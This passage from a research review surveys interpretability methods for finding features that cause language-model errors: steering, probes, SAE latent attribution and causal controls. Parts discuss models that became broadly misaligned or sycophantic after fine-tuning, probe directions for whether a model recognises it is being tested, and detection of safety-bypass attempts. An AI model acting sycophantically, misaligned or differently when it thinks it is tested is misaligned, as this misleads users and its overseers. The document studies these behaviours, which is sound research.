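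The latent for predicting incorrect code had an F1 score of 0.821. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged programs that are wrong, with recall, the share of wrong programs that get flagged:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The latent had a precision of 0.703 and a recall of 0.985. But only 29.9% of the model's programs passed, so flagging every program would give a precision of 0.701, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.824. Judged by F1, the latent is no better than flagging every program.

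The latent for predicting correct code had an F1 of only 0.504. Tahimic and Cheng conclude that the model represents errors as detectable anomalies but has no matching representation of correctness. However, labeling every program correct would give an F1 of 0.460, so most of the difference in F1 between this latent and the one for predicting errors arises because incorrect programs are more common.

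Steering with the "correct" latent repairs 4.04% of failing programs and breaks 14.66% of working ones, which amounts to 28 repairs and 44 new failures per 1,000 programs. The researchers propose steering only when the predicting latent flags an error. But at its current threshold, that latent also flags about 98% of the working programs, so this would protect very few of them.

They also removed the steering latent's direction from every weight matrix that writes to the activations. This broke 83.6% of the working programs, compared with 19.0% for a control latent. The model often wrote only comments or nothing, so the direction seems necessary for writing code, whether or not it is related to correctness. Removing the "incorrect" direction repaired 2.2% of the faulty programs, fewer than the control's 5.5%, so there is no sign that this direction produces errors.

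### Undoing the effect of a misleading hint

The best evidence that a correctness contrast can find a useful direction comes from errors with a known trigger. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions with and without a misleading cue, such as a user's remark that the answer is C. It covered seven kinds of cue.

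The researchers kept only questions that the model answered correctly without the cue. An answer "flipped" if the cue changed it to the suggested letter, and "resisted" if it stayed correct. The direction was the mean activation for flipped answers minus the mean for resisted ones. Both groups contain a cue and only questions the model can answer, so they don't differ in whether a cue is present or whether the model knows the answer.

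They averaged the directions from all but one dataset, then tested the average on the remaining dataset by subtracting it at the last prompt token in every layer. For each model, they chose the subtraction strength that recovered the most flipped answers while preserving at least 90% of the resisted ones.

| Model | Flipped answers recovered | Resisted answers preserved | Recovery relative to a random direction |
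|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.1% | 94.8% | 4.3 times |
| OLMo-2-7B | 15.7% | 92.8% | 9.9 times |
| Gemma-2-9B | 14.6% | 97.7% | 13 times |
| Mistral-7B | 13.2% | 90.4% | 8.9 times |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.4% | 96.4% | 31 times |

Steering along random directions at the same strength recovered less than 5% in every model. In all five models, the original steering fixed a larger share of wrong answers than the share of right answers it broke. Guessing would do the reverse, and a push towards one letter couldn't explain the result either, provided that the suggested letter varies between questions. Under the same steering, accuracy on prompts without a cue stayed between 94% and 98%.

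The flipped questions might be harder, in which case the direction could reflect low confidence. Gupta and colleagues tested this by giving the base models the questions without the cue and training probes to predict which ones would flip in the assistant versions. The average AUROCs for six kinds of cue were between 0.48 and 0.54, so the content of the questions seems to explain little of the flipping. The same test on the assistant models would be more convincing, because the steering experiments used those models' activations.

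The directions are only partly specific to a cue. In a separate test on Llama with stronger steering, a cue's own direction recovered 29.2% of the flipped answers, compared with an average of 21.9% for directions from other cues and 0.8% for a random direction. Much of the effect may therefore be a general resistance to misleading context. At the strengths in the table, at least four-fifths of the flipped answers stayed wrong. This may be partly because the researchers steered only the last token, while a cue could affect the answer through earlier ones.

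### Improvement by answering less

Steering can also improve a score by making a model abstain. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bias Scores*, demonstrate this with BBQ, a test for social stereotypes. Some of its questions lack the information needed to answer them, so the correct reply is "unknown". The bias score on these questions is

$$s = c\,(2p - 1)$$

where $c$ is the share of questions on which the model names a person or group instead of saying "unknown", and $p$ is the share of those answers that fit the stereotype. If the model names someone less often, a positive score falls even if $p$ stays the same.

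For questions about religion, steering Qwen2.5-7B lowered $c$ from 0.845 to 0.485 and the bias score from 0.075 to 0.072. Dividing the score by $c$ gives $2p-1$, which rose from 0.089 to 0.148. The answers the model still gave were therefore more stereotyped, even though the published score improved slightly.

The steering also made the model abstain when the text contained the answer. Across six categories, its answers to 20.8% of 1,500 such questions switched to "unknown". Accuracy on the religion questions fell from 48.4% to 8.4%.

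This setting was a stress test. The change in answer rate accounted for more than half of the change in score in only 17% of the 99 configurations. With Llama-3.2-3B, the answer rate hardly moved, while the bias score on questions with a definite answer fell in all six categories tested. Abstention is therefore a possible explanation for a change in score, but not the usual one. Abstention can also improve a hallucination rate if refusals count as successes, but the accuracy measure used to test H-Neuron suppression counts them as failures.

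### When random directions work too

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, used learned directions to steer two models of about 70 billion parameters away from errors such as anchoring on an irrelevant number or favoring the first option. The share of biased responses fell by 26% to 32%. But random directions and directions perpendicular to the learned ones also reduced bias, and the learned directions did only 1.6% better.

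Directions learned from one family of biases worked about as well on the others. The researchers conclude that the directions capture broad structure related to bias. But random directions also worked, so a simpler explanation may be that any strong enough disturbance disrupts a consistent behavior. The reported reductions may also be inflated, because the researchers searched 93 combinations of layer and strength per model with only 100 examples per family.

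The random comparison therefore changes the interpretation. In this experiment, the learned directions have almost no specific effect, but in the experiment with misleading cues, they account for most of the recovery.

### Choosing features by their estimated effect

So far, researchers have chosen features by how much their activations differed and tested the effects afterwards. OpenAI researchers used this approach to study unwanted behavior that appeared after fine-tuning. They compared a model before and after fine-tuning, selected the SAE latents whose activations differed most, and steered with each one. But the latents that change most need not influence the behavior. Steering with all of the roughly two million latents would take too much compute, so the method could miss an influential latent whose activation changed little. The method also requires two closely related models.

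In December 2025, Dupre la Tour and Mossing, in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, replaced it with a method that estimates each latent's effect before selection. Let $a_t$ be the activation at token $t$ of the prompt, $\bar{a}$ the average activation over many prompts, and $d_i$ the direction of latent $i$. Let $L$ be the loss on a given completion, which is higher when the model finds the completion less probable. Setting the latent's position along $d_i$ to its average would change the loss by approximately

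$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\big((a_t - \bar{a})\cdot d_i\big)$$

where $g_t$ is the gradient of $L$, the rate at which the loss changes as each entry of $a_t$ changes. The formula multiplies how far the latent is from its average by how sensitive the completion is to it. A single gradient calculation serves for all the latents, whereas exact ablation needs a separate run for each.

For example, suppose latent A is 5 units above its average but has no effect on the completion, while latent B is 1 unit above its average and has a gradient of −0.2. A's attribution is 0 and B's is 0.2. If $L$ is the negative log-probability of the whole completion, resetting B would multiply that probability by about $e^{-0.2} \approx 0.82$. Ranking by distance from the average would still put A first.

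To focus on the unwanted behavior, the researchers take one completion that shows it, $C$, and another from the same prompt that does not, $C'$. They subtract the two attributions and average over tokens and pairs. The activations at the prompt's tokens are the same for both completions because the completions come later, so the difference is

$$\delta_{i,t}(C) - \delta_{i,t}(C') = -\big((g_t^{C} - g_t^{C'})\cdot d_i\big)\,\big((a_t - \bar{a})\cdot d_i\big)$$

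An ordinary activation contrast at these tokens would be exactly zero. Attribution finds latents that were active in the prompt and made one completion more likely relative to the other. It could still select a latent that favors some incidental property of the unwanted completion, such as an angry tone. The estimate also assumes a roughly linear effect, so it will miss a large effect if the loss is flat near the current activation but steep further away.

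Dupre la Tour and Mossing tested the method in two case studies. The first used 35 pairs of completions from a model that had become broadly misaligned after training on inaccurate health information. The second used 148 pairs from a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs inappropriately. In each study, they took the 100 latents with the highest attribution differences and the 100 with the highest activation differences. They steered the misbehaving model away from each latent and a separate, well-behaved model towards it, and GPT-5 graded the results. In both studies, more of the latents chosen by attribution changed the behavior, and their average effect was larger.

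The attribution ranking differs from the activation ranking in two ways. It uses the gradient, and it compares completions from one model rather than comparing two models. We therefore can't tell how much of the improvement comes from the gradient.

The same latent ranked first in both studies. It activated on heated political arguments, and steering the well-behaved models with it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. The researchers named it "provocative" because it made the model write incendiary text. A grader would probably call such text misaligned regardless of what caused the original behavior. Steering a misbehaving model away from a latent therefore gives better evidence that the latent contributed to its behavior.

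Gradients also helped on BBQ. Li and colleagues found that the usual contrastive direction was almost perpendicular to the one that most affected the choice between stereotyped and other answers. In Qwen2.5-7B, steering with a gradient-based direction affected stereotyping more than steering with the contrastive direction, and it changed the rate of abstentions ("unknown" answers) by 0.5 percentage points instead of 7.1. In Llama-3.2-3B, where abstention was not a problem, the gradient-based direction did worse than the contrastive one.

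### When right and wrong answers use the same mechanism

All of these methods look for something that makes wrong answers different. But a model might produce right and wrong answers by the same steps and make a mistake in only one of them.

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) used interchange interventions to find out how Alpaca, an early 7-billion-parameter assistant model, determines whether a price lies between two bounds. Alpaca answered correctly 85% of the time. They proposed several algorithms, such as checking the price against each bound or measuring its distance from the midpoint. For each one, they searched for a part of the activation that behaved like one of the algorithm's intermediate steps. If the match is good, copying that part from one prompt to another should change the answer to the one the algorithm would give.

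The algorithms that check the bounds predicted the answers after at least 85% of the interventions at the best locations. The midpoint algorithm and another that stores the whole interval peaked at about 72%. This is strong evidence that Alpaca represents whether the price passes each bound and uses the result.

A model that works this way could give a wrong answer by misjudging one bound and then proceeding as usual. Wu and colleagues note that the score occasionally exceeded the model's own accuracy because a copied state improved on the original. This fits the idea that some errors come from a wrong value in an otherwise normal mechanism, but it doesn't prove it, because Alpaca answered most of the prompts correctly.

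A correctness contrast could miss a feature that determines the model's answers. Suppose a feature is 1 when the model classifies a price as within the bounds and 0 otherwise, and that this feature alone determines the answer. If the model answers yes in half of its correct outputs and half of its incorrect ones, the feature's mean is 0.5 in both groups and its AUROC is 0.5. Yet reversing the feature would reverse every answer. The contrast would rank this feature last and might instead select one for prices close to a bound, where mistakes are more likely.

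Causally identified features can still help predict errors. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, studied five tasks, including the price task, mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Their most successful method copies the causal feature from a new prompt into several prompts that the model answers correctly. If the model then gives the same answer it gave to the new prompt, that answer probably came from the usual mechanism, so the method predicts that it is correct.

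On ordinary price prompts, the causal method had an AUROC of 0.907, below the 0.955 of a probe at the last prompt token. When the researchers changed the currency format, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.627 and the causal method's only to 0.856. The causal method did best in eight of ten tests with altered prompts.

Both the procedure and the features contribute to this advantage. With an ordinary probe, switching from the last token to the causal features raised the AUROC by 0.02 to 0.22 in six of the ten tests. It made almost no difference in the other four, where the last token may already have contained the causal feature.

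A feature can strongly affect the answer but predict its correctness poorly. Huang and colleagues found some early-layer features like this, probably because the model computes them equally well whether its final answer is right or wrong. The copying method can also miss errors. If the model misjudges a bound and answers accordingly, copying the feature will reproduce the same wrong answer, and the method will predict that the answer is right.

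## Which controls separate a cause of error from a correlate?

Changing a feature is the most direct test of whether it causes errors, but doing this for hundreds of thousands of features takes too much compute. Researchers first narrow the candidates with controls that need only recorded answers and activations. Each control rules out one rival explanation, but some can discard a real cause.

### Memorisation and luck

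A flexible probe can learn almost any set of labels, so high accuracy may reflect the probe more than the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this problem on ELMo, an early language model. Their real task was to predict each word's part of speech from its activation. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 labels at random and kept that label wherever the word appeared. A probe could succeed at this only by memorising words. They defined

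$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A linear probe was 97.2% accurate on the real task and 71.2% accurate on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer was 97.3% and 92.8% accurate, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The second probe's accuracy on the real task is weaker evidence about ELMo, because that probe could memorise random labels almost as well.

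For a correctness probe, a researcher could give each name in the questions a random label and test the probe on new questions about the same names. This would show whether the probe had memorised names, but it would not detect confounders. In the invented example of easy and hard questions, a feature that marks every answer to a hard question as wrong is 80% accurate on correctness and about 50% accurate on random labels. Its selectivity is about 30 points, although it tracks only difficulty. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore overstates the case when it takes high selectivity to mean that the activations genuinely encode the target property.

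Accuracy on the control task also depends on the model being probed. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), it fell substantially when a model with random weights replaced the trained one. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the control task is too unlike language, since a real word can be a noun in one sentence and a verb in another.

Random labels are also useful for checking a whole selection procedure. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, did this for directions meant to show whether a model recognises that someone is testing it. A published direction was the average difference between paired activations $a_i$ and $b_i$. Noël flipped the sign of each difference at random:

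$$d(s) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i s_i\,(a_i - b_i), \qquad s_i \in \{-1, +1\}$$

Directions with no intended meaning still reached 70% to 116% of the published scores across four models and two prompt formats. One reason is that the score was the largest value of $|\text{AUROC} - 0.5|$ over all layers, and even a meaningless direction does fairly well at its best layer. A researcher could apply the same check to within-question pairs by randomly swapping which answer counts as wrong, then repeating every selection step, including the choice of layer.

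### Visible wording

A surface baseline shows how well the text alone predicts the label. It is usually a classifier trained on TF-IDF features, which are word counts weighted toward rare words. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), such a classifier came within 0.01 to 0.08 AUROC of the activation probes. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.98 from wording alone for detecting toxic text and attempts to bypass a model's safety training. For sentiment, wording scored 0.83 and activations 0.97, probably because word counts don't capture the meaning of phrases such as "not bad".

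Activations may add very little when predicting correctness. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, they improved accuracy by at most 3 percentage points over the strongest baseline, which was within the noise. They were more useful for distinguishing refusals from invented answers, where they outperformed predictions based on the wording by 7.4 points.

Whether a probe seems to detect more than the text reveals depends on the text classifier it is compared with. On Kirin's first set of logic questions, a probe on activations from the first 48 tokens of reasoning scored 0.758 and a TF-IDF classifier scored 0.641, which suggests that the activations contain something the text lacks. But DeBERTa, a language model fine-tuned on the same text, scored 0.770. When Kirin relabeled each answer by the first conclusion it stated, DeBERTa's score fell to 0.523 and the probe's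 rose to 0.777.

In principle, a strong enough classifier could always match the probe, because the model computes its activations from the same text. So a surface baseline measures how easily a classifier can extract the information, not whether the model uses it. A feature that causes errors can also visibly change the text. If it makes the model rush and the first sentences of the output show this, word counts may predict errors as well as the feature does.

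### Differences in difficulty

Suppose the invented example has a second feature, which averages 0.6 on wrong answers and 0.4 on right ones at both levels of difficulty.

| | Difficulty feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|
| Mean on wrong answers | 0.875 | 0.6 |
| Mean on right answers | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| Raw gap | 0.625 | 0.2 |
| Gap among easy questions | 0 | 0.2 |
| Gap among hard questions | 0 | 0.2 |

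Ranking by raw gap puts the difficulty feature first by a wide margin. Stratification compares right and wrong answers within each level of difficulty $g$ and then averages the gaps:

$$\theta_{\text{strat}} = \sum_g v_g\,(\mu_{\text{wrong},g} - \mu_{\text{right},g}), \qquad \sum_g v_g = 1$$

The difficulty feature's gap is now 0 and the second feature's is still 0.2, so their order reverses whatever the weights $v_g$ are.

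The two features differ even more on the conflict cases, which are the wrong answers to easy questions and the right answers to hard ones. In these cases, the difficulty feature has an AUROC of 0 for detecting errors, because it is 0 on every wrong answer and 1 on every right one. The second feature has an AUROC of 0.6 if it takes only the values 0 and 1.

This reversal requires an accurate measure of difficulty. If the ratings are wrong for one in five questions at each level, the group rated easy contains 800 easy questions and 200 hard ones. The difficulty feature's gap is then 0.56 in that group and 0.39 in the group rated hard. The average, 0.48, is more than twice the second feature's gap, so the difficulty feature still wrongly ranks first.

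Stratification also runs out of data quickly. Five variables with four levels each make 1,024 groups, so 2,000 answers would leave about two per group. Zohrabi and colleagues instead balanced their training data, in their case for an object's position in a caption. Balancing has the same limit because it needs examples of every combination.

Regression can handle more variables. The researcher predicts the feature $x$ from the nuisance variables $c_k$ and keeps the remainder:

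$$x_{\text{adj}} = x - \Big(\hat b_0 + \sum_k \hat b_k\,c_k\Big)$$

The brain-imaging study *Automatic and Fast Encoding of Representational Uncertainty* removed the effects of eight visual properties of its images from each sensor's signal in this way. The method assumes that these effects are linear and additive. If a feature is high for both very short and very long prompts, a straight-line fit may remove almost none of its dependence on length.

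*Structural differences in adolescent brains can predict alcohol misuse* tested whether brain scans still predicted sex and recruitment site after each correction for those variables. A researcher could similarly train a new probe to predict difficulty from the adjusted activations. If the probe succeeds, the adjustment was incomplete.

An analysis can also discard nuisance variables by accident. Kirin at first compressed 24,576 activation values and a few surface features together, which left the surface features with about 0.01% of the weight. When it compressed only the activations and added proof depth and prompt length to the baseline, the apparent gain from activations on the first set of questions fell from 0.243 to 0.073 (95% interval −0.014 to 0.162).

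All of these methods control only for variables the researcher has thought of and measured. The second feature would pass them even if it tracked the model's verdict on its own answer, which Lu found to outweigh correctness when the two conflict.

### Everything that the question fixes

Repeated answers to the same question make it possible to control for difficulty without measuring it. Let $x_{qa}$ be the feature's value on answer $a$ to question $q$, and let $y_{qa}$ be 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. The fixed-effects model is

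$$x_{qa} = \alpha_q + \beta\,y_{qa} + \varepsilon_{qa}$$

Each question has its own constant, $\alpha_q$, which absorbs whatever its answers share, whether or not anyone thought to measure it. The gap between wrong and right answers is $\beta$, and $\varepsilon_{qa}$ is the remaining variation. Subtracting each question's average removes $\alpha_q$, and least squares then gives

$$\hat\beta = \frac{\sum_q \omega_q\,(\bar x_q^{\text{wrong}} - \bar x_q^{\text{right}})}{\sum_q \omega_q}, \qquad \omega_q = \frac{r_q\,w_q}{r_q + w_q}$$

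where $r_q$ and $w_q$ count the right and wrong answers. A question with five of each has a weight of 2.5, and one with nine right answers and one wrong has a weight of 0.9. Questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong have no weight.

The result therefore describes only questions with both right and wrong answers, which were 130 of the 1,164 in Kirin's second set. In the invented example, if each question were answered twice independently, 18% of the easy questions and 42% of the hard ones would get one right and one wrong answer, so 70% of the questions kept would be hard.

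Errors that the model makes every time are left out of the estimate $\hat\beta$. A feature that leads the model to repeat a false association could therefore cause many errors in ordinary use without affecting $\hat\beta$. Sampling more answers brings in some of the missing questions, but not those that the model never gets right.

Fixed effects also can't test a feature measured before the answer begins, because its value is the same on every attempt at a question. At later tokens, they don't control for anything that differs between answers to the same question, such as length, haste and self-judgement.

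### How a control can hide a real cause

Stratifying put the second feature first, but the difficulty feature could still be the one that produces errors. The effect of adjusting for difficulty depends on the causal path:

| Causal path | Role of the feature | Gap after adjusting for difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty changes the feature and separately causes errors | Correlate | Disappears |
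| Difficulty changes the feature, which causes errors | Cause | Shrinks or disappears |
| The feature causes errors and is unrelated to difficulty | Cause | Remains |
| A wrong answer changes the feature afterwards | Correlate | Usually remains |

For the second path, suppose the feature is active on 90% of hard questions and 10% of easy ones. At either difficulty, the model is wrong 70% of the time when the feature is active and 10% of the time when it is not. The feature's mean is again 0.875 on wrong answers and 0.25 on right ones, a gap of 0.625. The gap is 0.40 among easy questions and 0.23 among hard ones. Adjusting for difficulty therefore removes about half of the gap, even though the feature directly causes the errors.

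If the feature is active on every hard question and no easy question, as in the original example, the gap falls to zero, and only an intervention can distinguish the first path from the second.

Epidemiologists use the term over-adjustment for an adjustment that increases bias, often because it includes a mediator, a variable through which the cause has its effect. *The curse of dimensionality*, a study of childhood diarrhoea in Kenya, explains that researchers estimating the effect of an intermediate variable should adjust for an upstream variable that also affects the outcome directly, but should leave out the intermediate variable when estimating the effect of the upstream one. Adjusting for difficulty, the upstream variable, is therefore legitimate in a study of a feature's effect, but it fails when difficulty determines so much of the feature that little variation remains.

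Adjusting for a variable that the feature affects is a more serious mistake. Suppose a feature makes the model stop reasoning early, and stopping early produces the error. Comparing only answers of equal length removes this path from the estimate. Smit, Boroumand and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not always towards the null* that if the whole effect runs through a mediator, adjusting for that mediator gives an estimate of exactly zero.

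Adjustment can also exaggerate a harmful effect. In a simulation by Smit and colleagues, higher education raised the risk of breast cancer by 2 percentage points in total, but by 13 points after adjusting for smoking, because education reduced smoking and the adjustment removed that protective path. Similarly, if a feature makes a model guess but also makes it reason for longer, adjusting for length might make the feature look more harmful than it is.

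Adjusting for a variable can even create a correlation between the feature and the error if both affect that variable, which is then called a collider. For example, a feature might be active on half of 200 right answers and half of 200 wrong ones. The model later endorses every right answer, but endorses a wrong answer only if the feature is active. Among the endorsed answers, the feature is active on all 100 wrong ones but only half of the 200 right ones. This gap of 0.5 makes it look like an error feature, although it is unrelated to errors across all 400 answers.

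The order of the text helps researchers avoid these mistakes. A feature cannot affect what the prompt fixes, such as difficulty, subject and format, but it can affect the answer's length, its probability and the model's later verdict. A researcher can adjust for the variables fixed by the prompt and report results with and without adjusting for the later ones.

### What success on new data proves

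As with the H-Neurons, success on new datasets makes luck an unlikely explanation but does not rule out a confounder such as difficulty.

Ordinary test data may also fail to expose a shortcut. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." From layer 4 on, the probes were almost perfect on new statements of the same kind. On negated statements, however, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had AUROCs near 0, while those from the middle layers did well. This suggests that Levinstein and Herrmann's result with negation depends partly on the layer. Bürger and colleagues' two truth directions may also reflect a transitional stage. At layer 12, which they studied, the general direction and the negation-dependent one explained about equal shares of the truth-related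 variation, but the general direction explained more in later layers.

A probe may fail to transfer even if the activations contain the relevant information and a shared direction exists. Poulis and colleagues also used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on these statements scored 0.82 on new examples. A probe trained on similar statements about two cities scored only 0.57 on the five-city statements, so it missed information that the activations contained. The five-city statements were also longer, so counting may not be the only reason the two-city probe failed.

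The general direction in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* came from a probe trained on every type of truth in the study. Its success shows that one direction can fit them all, not that it would work on a new type. The paper could predict almost exactly how well a probe would transfer from the similarity between its weights $w_A$ and those of a probe trained on the new data, $w_B$:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

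Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the test activations, so directions along which the activations hardly vary have little effect on the measure. This measure explained 98% of the variation in transfer, while ordinary cosine similarity explained 56%. A low ordinary cosine alone therefore doesn't show that two probes detect different things.

The direction that transfers best may not steer a model toward correct answers. The paper steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and measured the ratio of the probability of a correct answer to that of a wrong one. Directions specific to one type of truth raised this ratio by about 5% on average, while the general direction lowered it by about 7%. Both effects are small. The paper suggests that the general direction did worse because it also contains variation related to sycophancy, which was irrelevant to the factual questions tested.

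Testing on new questions under the same prompt is a weak form of transfer. Noël built directions from 36 pairs of prompts with identical task text, where one prompt in each pair announced a test and the other suggested ordinary use. Two directions from the same pair but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs averaged 0.37. Across four Qwen2.5 models, scores rose with model size for 21 of the pairs and fell for 15.

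Noël estimates how reliably such a study can rank models when it averages over $k$ pairs of prompts and $n$ sets of tasks:

$$R = \frac{V_{\text{model}}}{V_{\text{model}} + \dfrac{V_{\text{prompt}}}{k} + \dfrac{V_{\text{task}}}{n} + \dfrac{V_{\text{rest}}}{kn}}$$

Here $V_{\text{model}}$ is the real variation between models, $V_{\text{prompt}}$ and $V_{\text{task}}$ measure how much the differences between models depend on the prompts and on the tasks, and $V_{\text{rest}}$ is the remaining variation. A reliability of 1 is perfect. With one pair of prompts and one set of tasks, the estimated reliability was 0.018. Unlimited tasks would raise it only to 0.021, and unlimited prompts to 0.541. These figures come from four models and concern the recognition of tests, so they may not apply to error features.

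Truth directions also depend on the prompt. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before simple factual statements, the directions they found were almost perpendicular to those found without the question. Such instructions also improved transfer in some cases. A probe trained on two-step arithmetic averaged 0.96 on factual statements with the instructions but did much worse without them.

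### From candidate to causal feature

*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues, 2026) shows how to order the tests. It studies PolarBERT, a model that estimates the direction of neutrinos from flashes of light in the Antarctic ice. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 1,024 latents on the model's 256-number summary of each event. They divided a million simulated events into five separate sets. They used two to train and check the autoencoder, and the other three to find candidate latents, validate them and intervene on them. They fixed each threshold before the corresponding test.

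A candidate latent first had to separate two kinds of event with an AUROC of at least 0.75. It then had to keep separating them after the researchers matched the events on nuisance variables such as total brightness and direction. They call this step selectivity, though it differs from Hewitt and Liang's measure of the same name. Finally, they set the latent to zero, or gave it values from the other kind of event, and compared the effect with that of doing the same to 20 control latents that were active about as often.

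One latent responded to bright events with little noise. Its AUROC was 0.91 before matching and 0.79 after, so it passed the first two steps. Setting it to zero changed the error in the estimated direction by 0.03°, about the same as for the controls. Replacing the whole summary with its average changed the estimate by 56°.

Another latent rose with brightness on average but failed the matching test. Setting it to zero still increased the error by 11° to 15°. Raising it above its natural value also increased the error, so it seems to support the estimate in general rather than represent brightness. A study that intervened only on latents that passed the matching test would have missed this latent.

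The researchers then trained a second output network to predict the size of PolarBERT's error from the same summary. Setting the first latent to zero multiplied the sum of the predicted error and one degree by about 1.36. The latent therefore had a clear effect on the second network's output but almost none on the first's. In a language model, a feature could likewise affect the model's assessment of its answer but not the answer itself, so anyone who claims that a feature has a causal effect has to specify which output it affects.

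PolarBERT is an easier case than a language model in one respect. Its output networks read only the summary, so no other part of the model could compensate for the intervention. With that difference in mind, a study of error features could proceed as follows:

1. State which output the feature is supposed to affect, and write down the possible causal paths. List the variables that the prompt fixes separately from those that the feature could influence.
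2. Sample several answers to each question under several prompts, and check the correctness labels. Divide the questions into sets for selection, validation and intervention, and fix the thresholds.
3. On the selection set, rank the features by raw gap and again by within-question gap. Keep the top candidates from both lists, because a cause that acts through difficulty may appear only in the first.
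4. On the validation set, drop the candidates that do no better than features selected with shuffled labels. Compare the rest with surface baselines.
5. Stratify by the variables that the prompt fixes, and test the candidates on conflict cases. Keep a candidate whose gap disappears, but mark it as either a correlate of difficulty or a link between difficulty and error.
6. Repeat the tests with new prompts, new subjects and, for SAE latents, a second autoencoder.
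7. On the intervention set, change each remaining candidate before the model commits to an answer, and do the same with matched random features. Count the answers corrected and the answers broken.

In the invented example, the difficulty feature would reach the last step with a gap of zero at both levels of difficulty. If switching it off on hard questions corrected many more answers than switching off random features did, and made few correct answers wrong, it would be a cause of errors despite the zero gaps.
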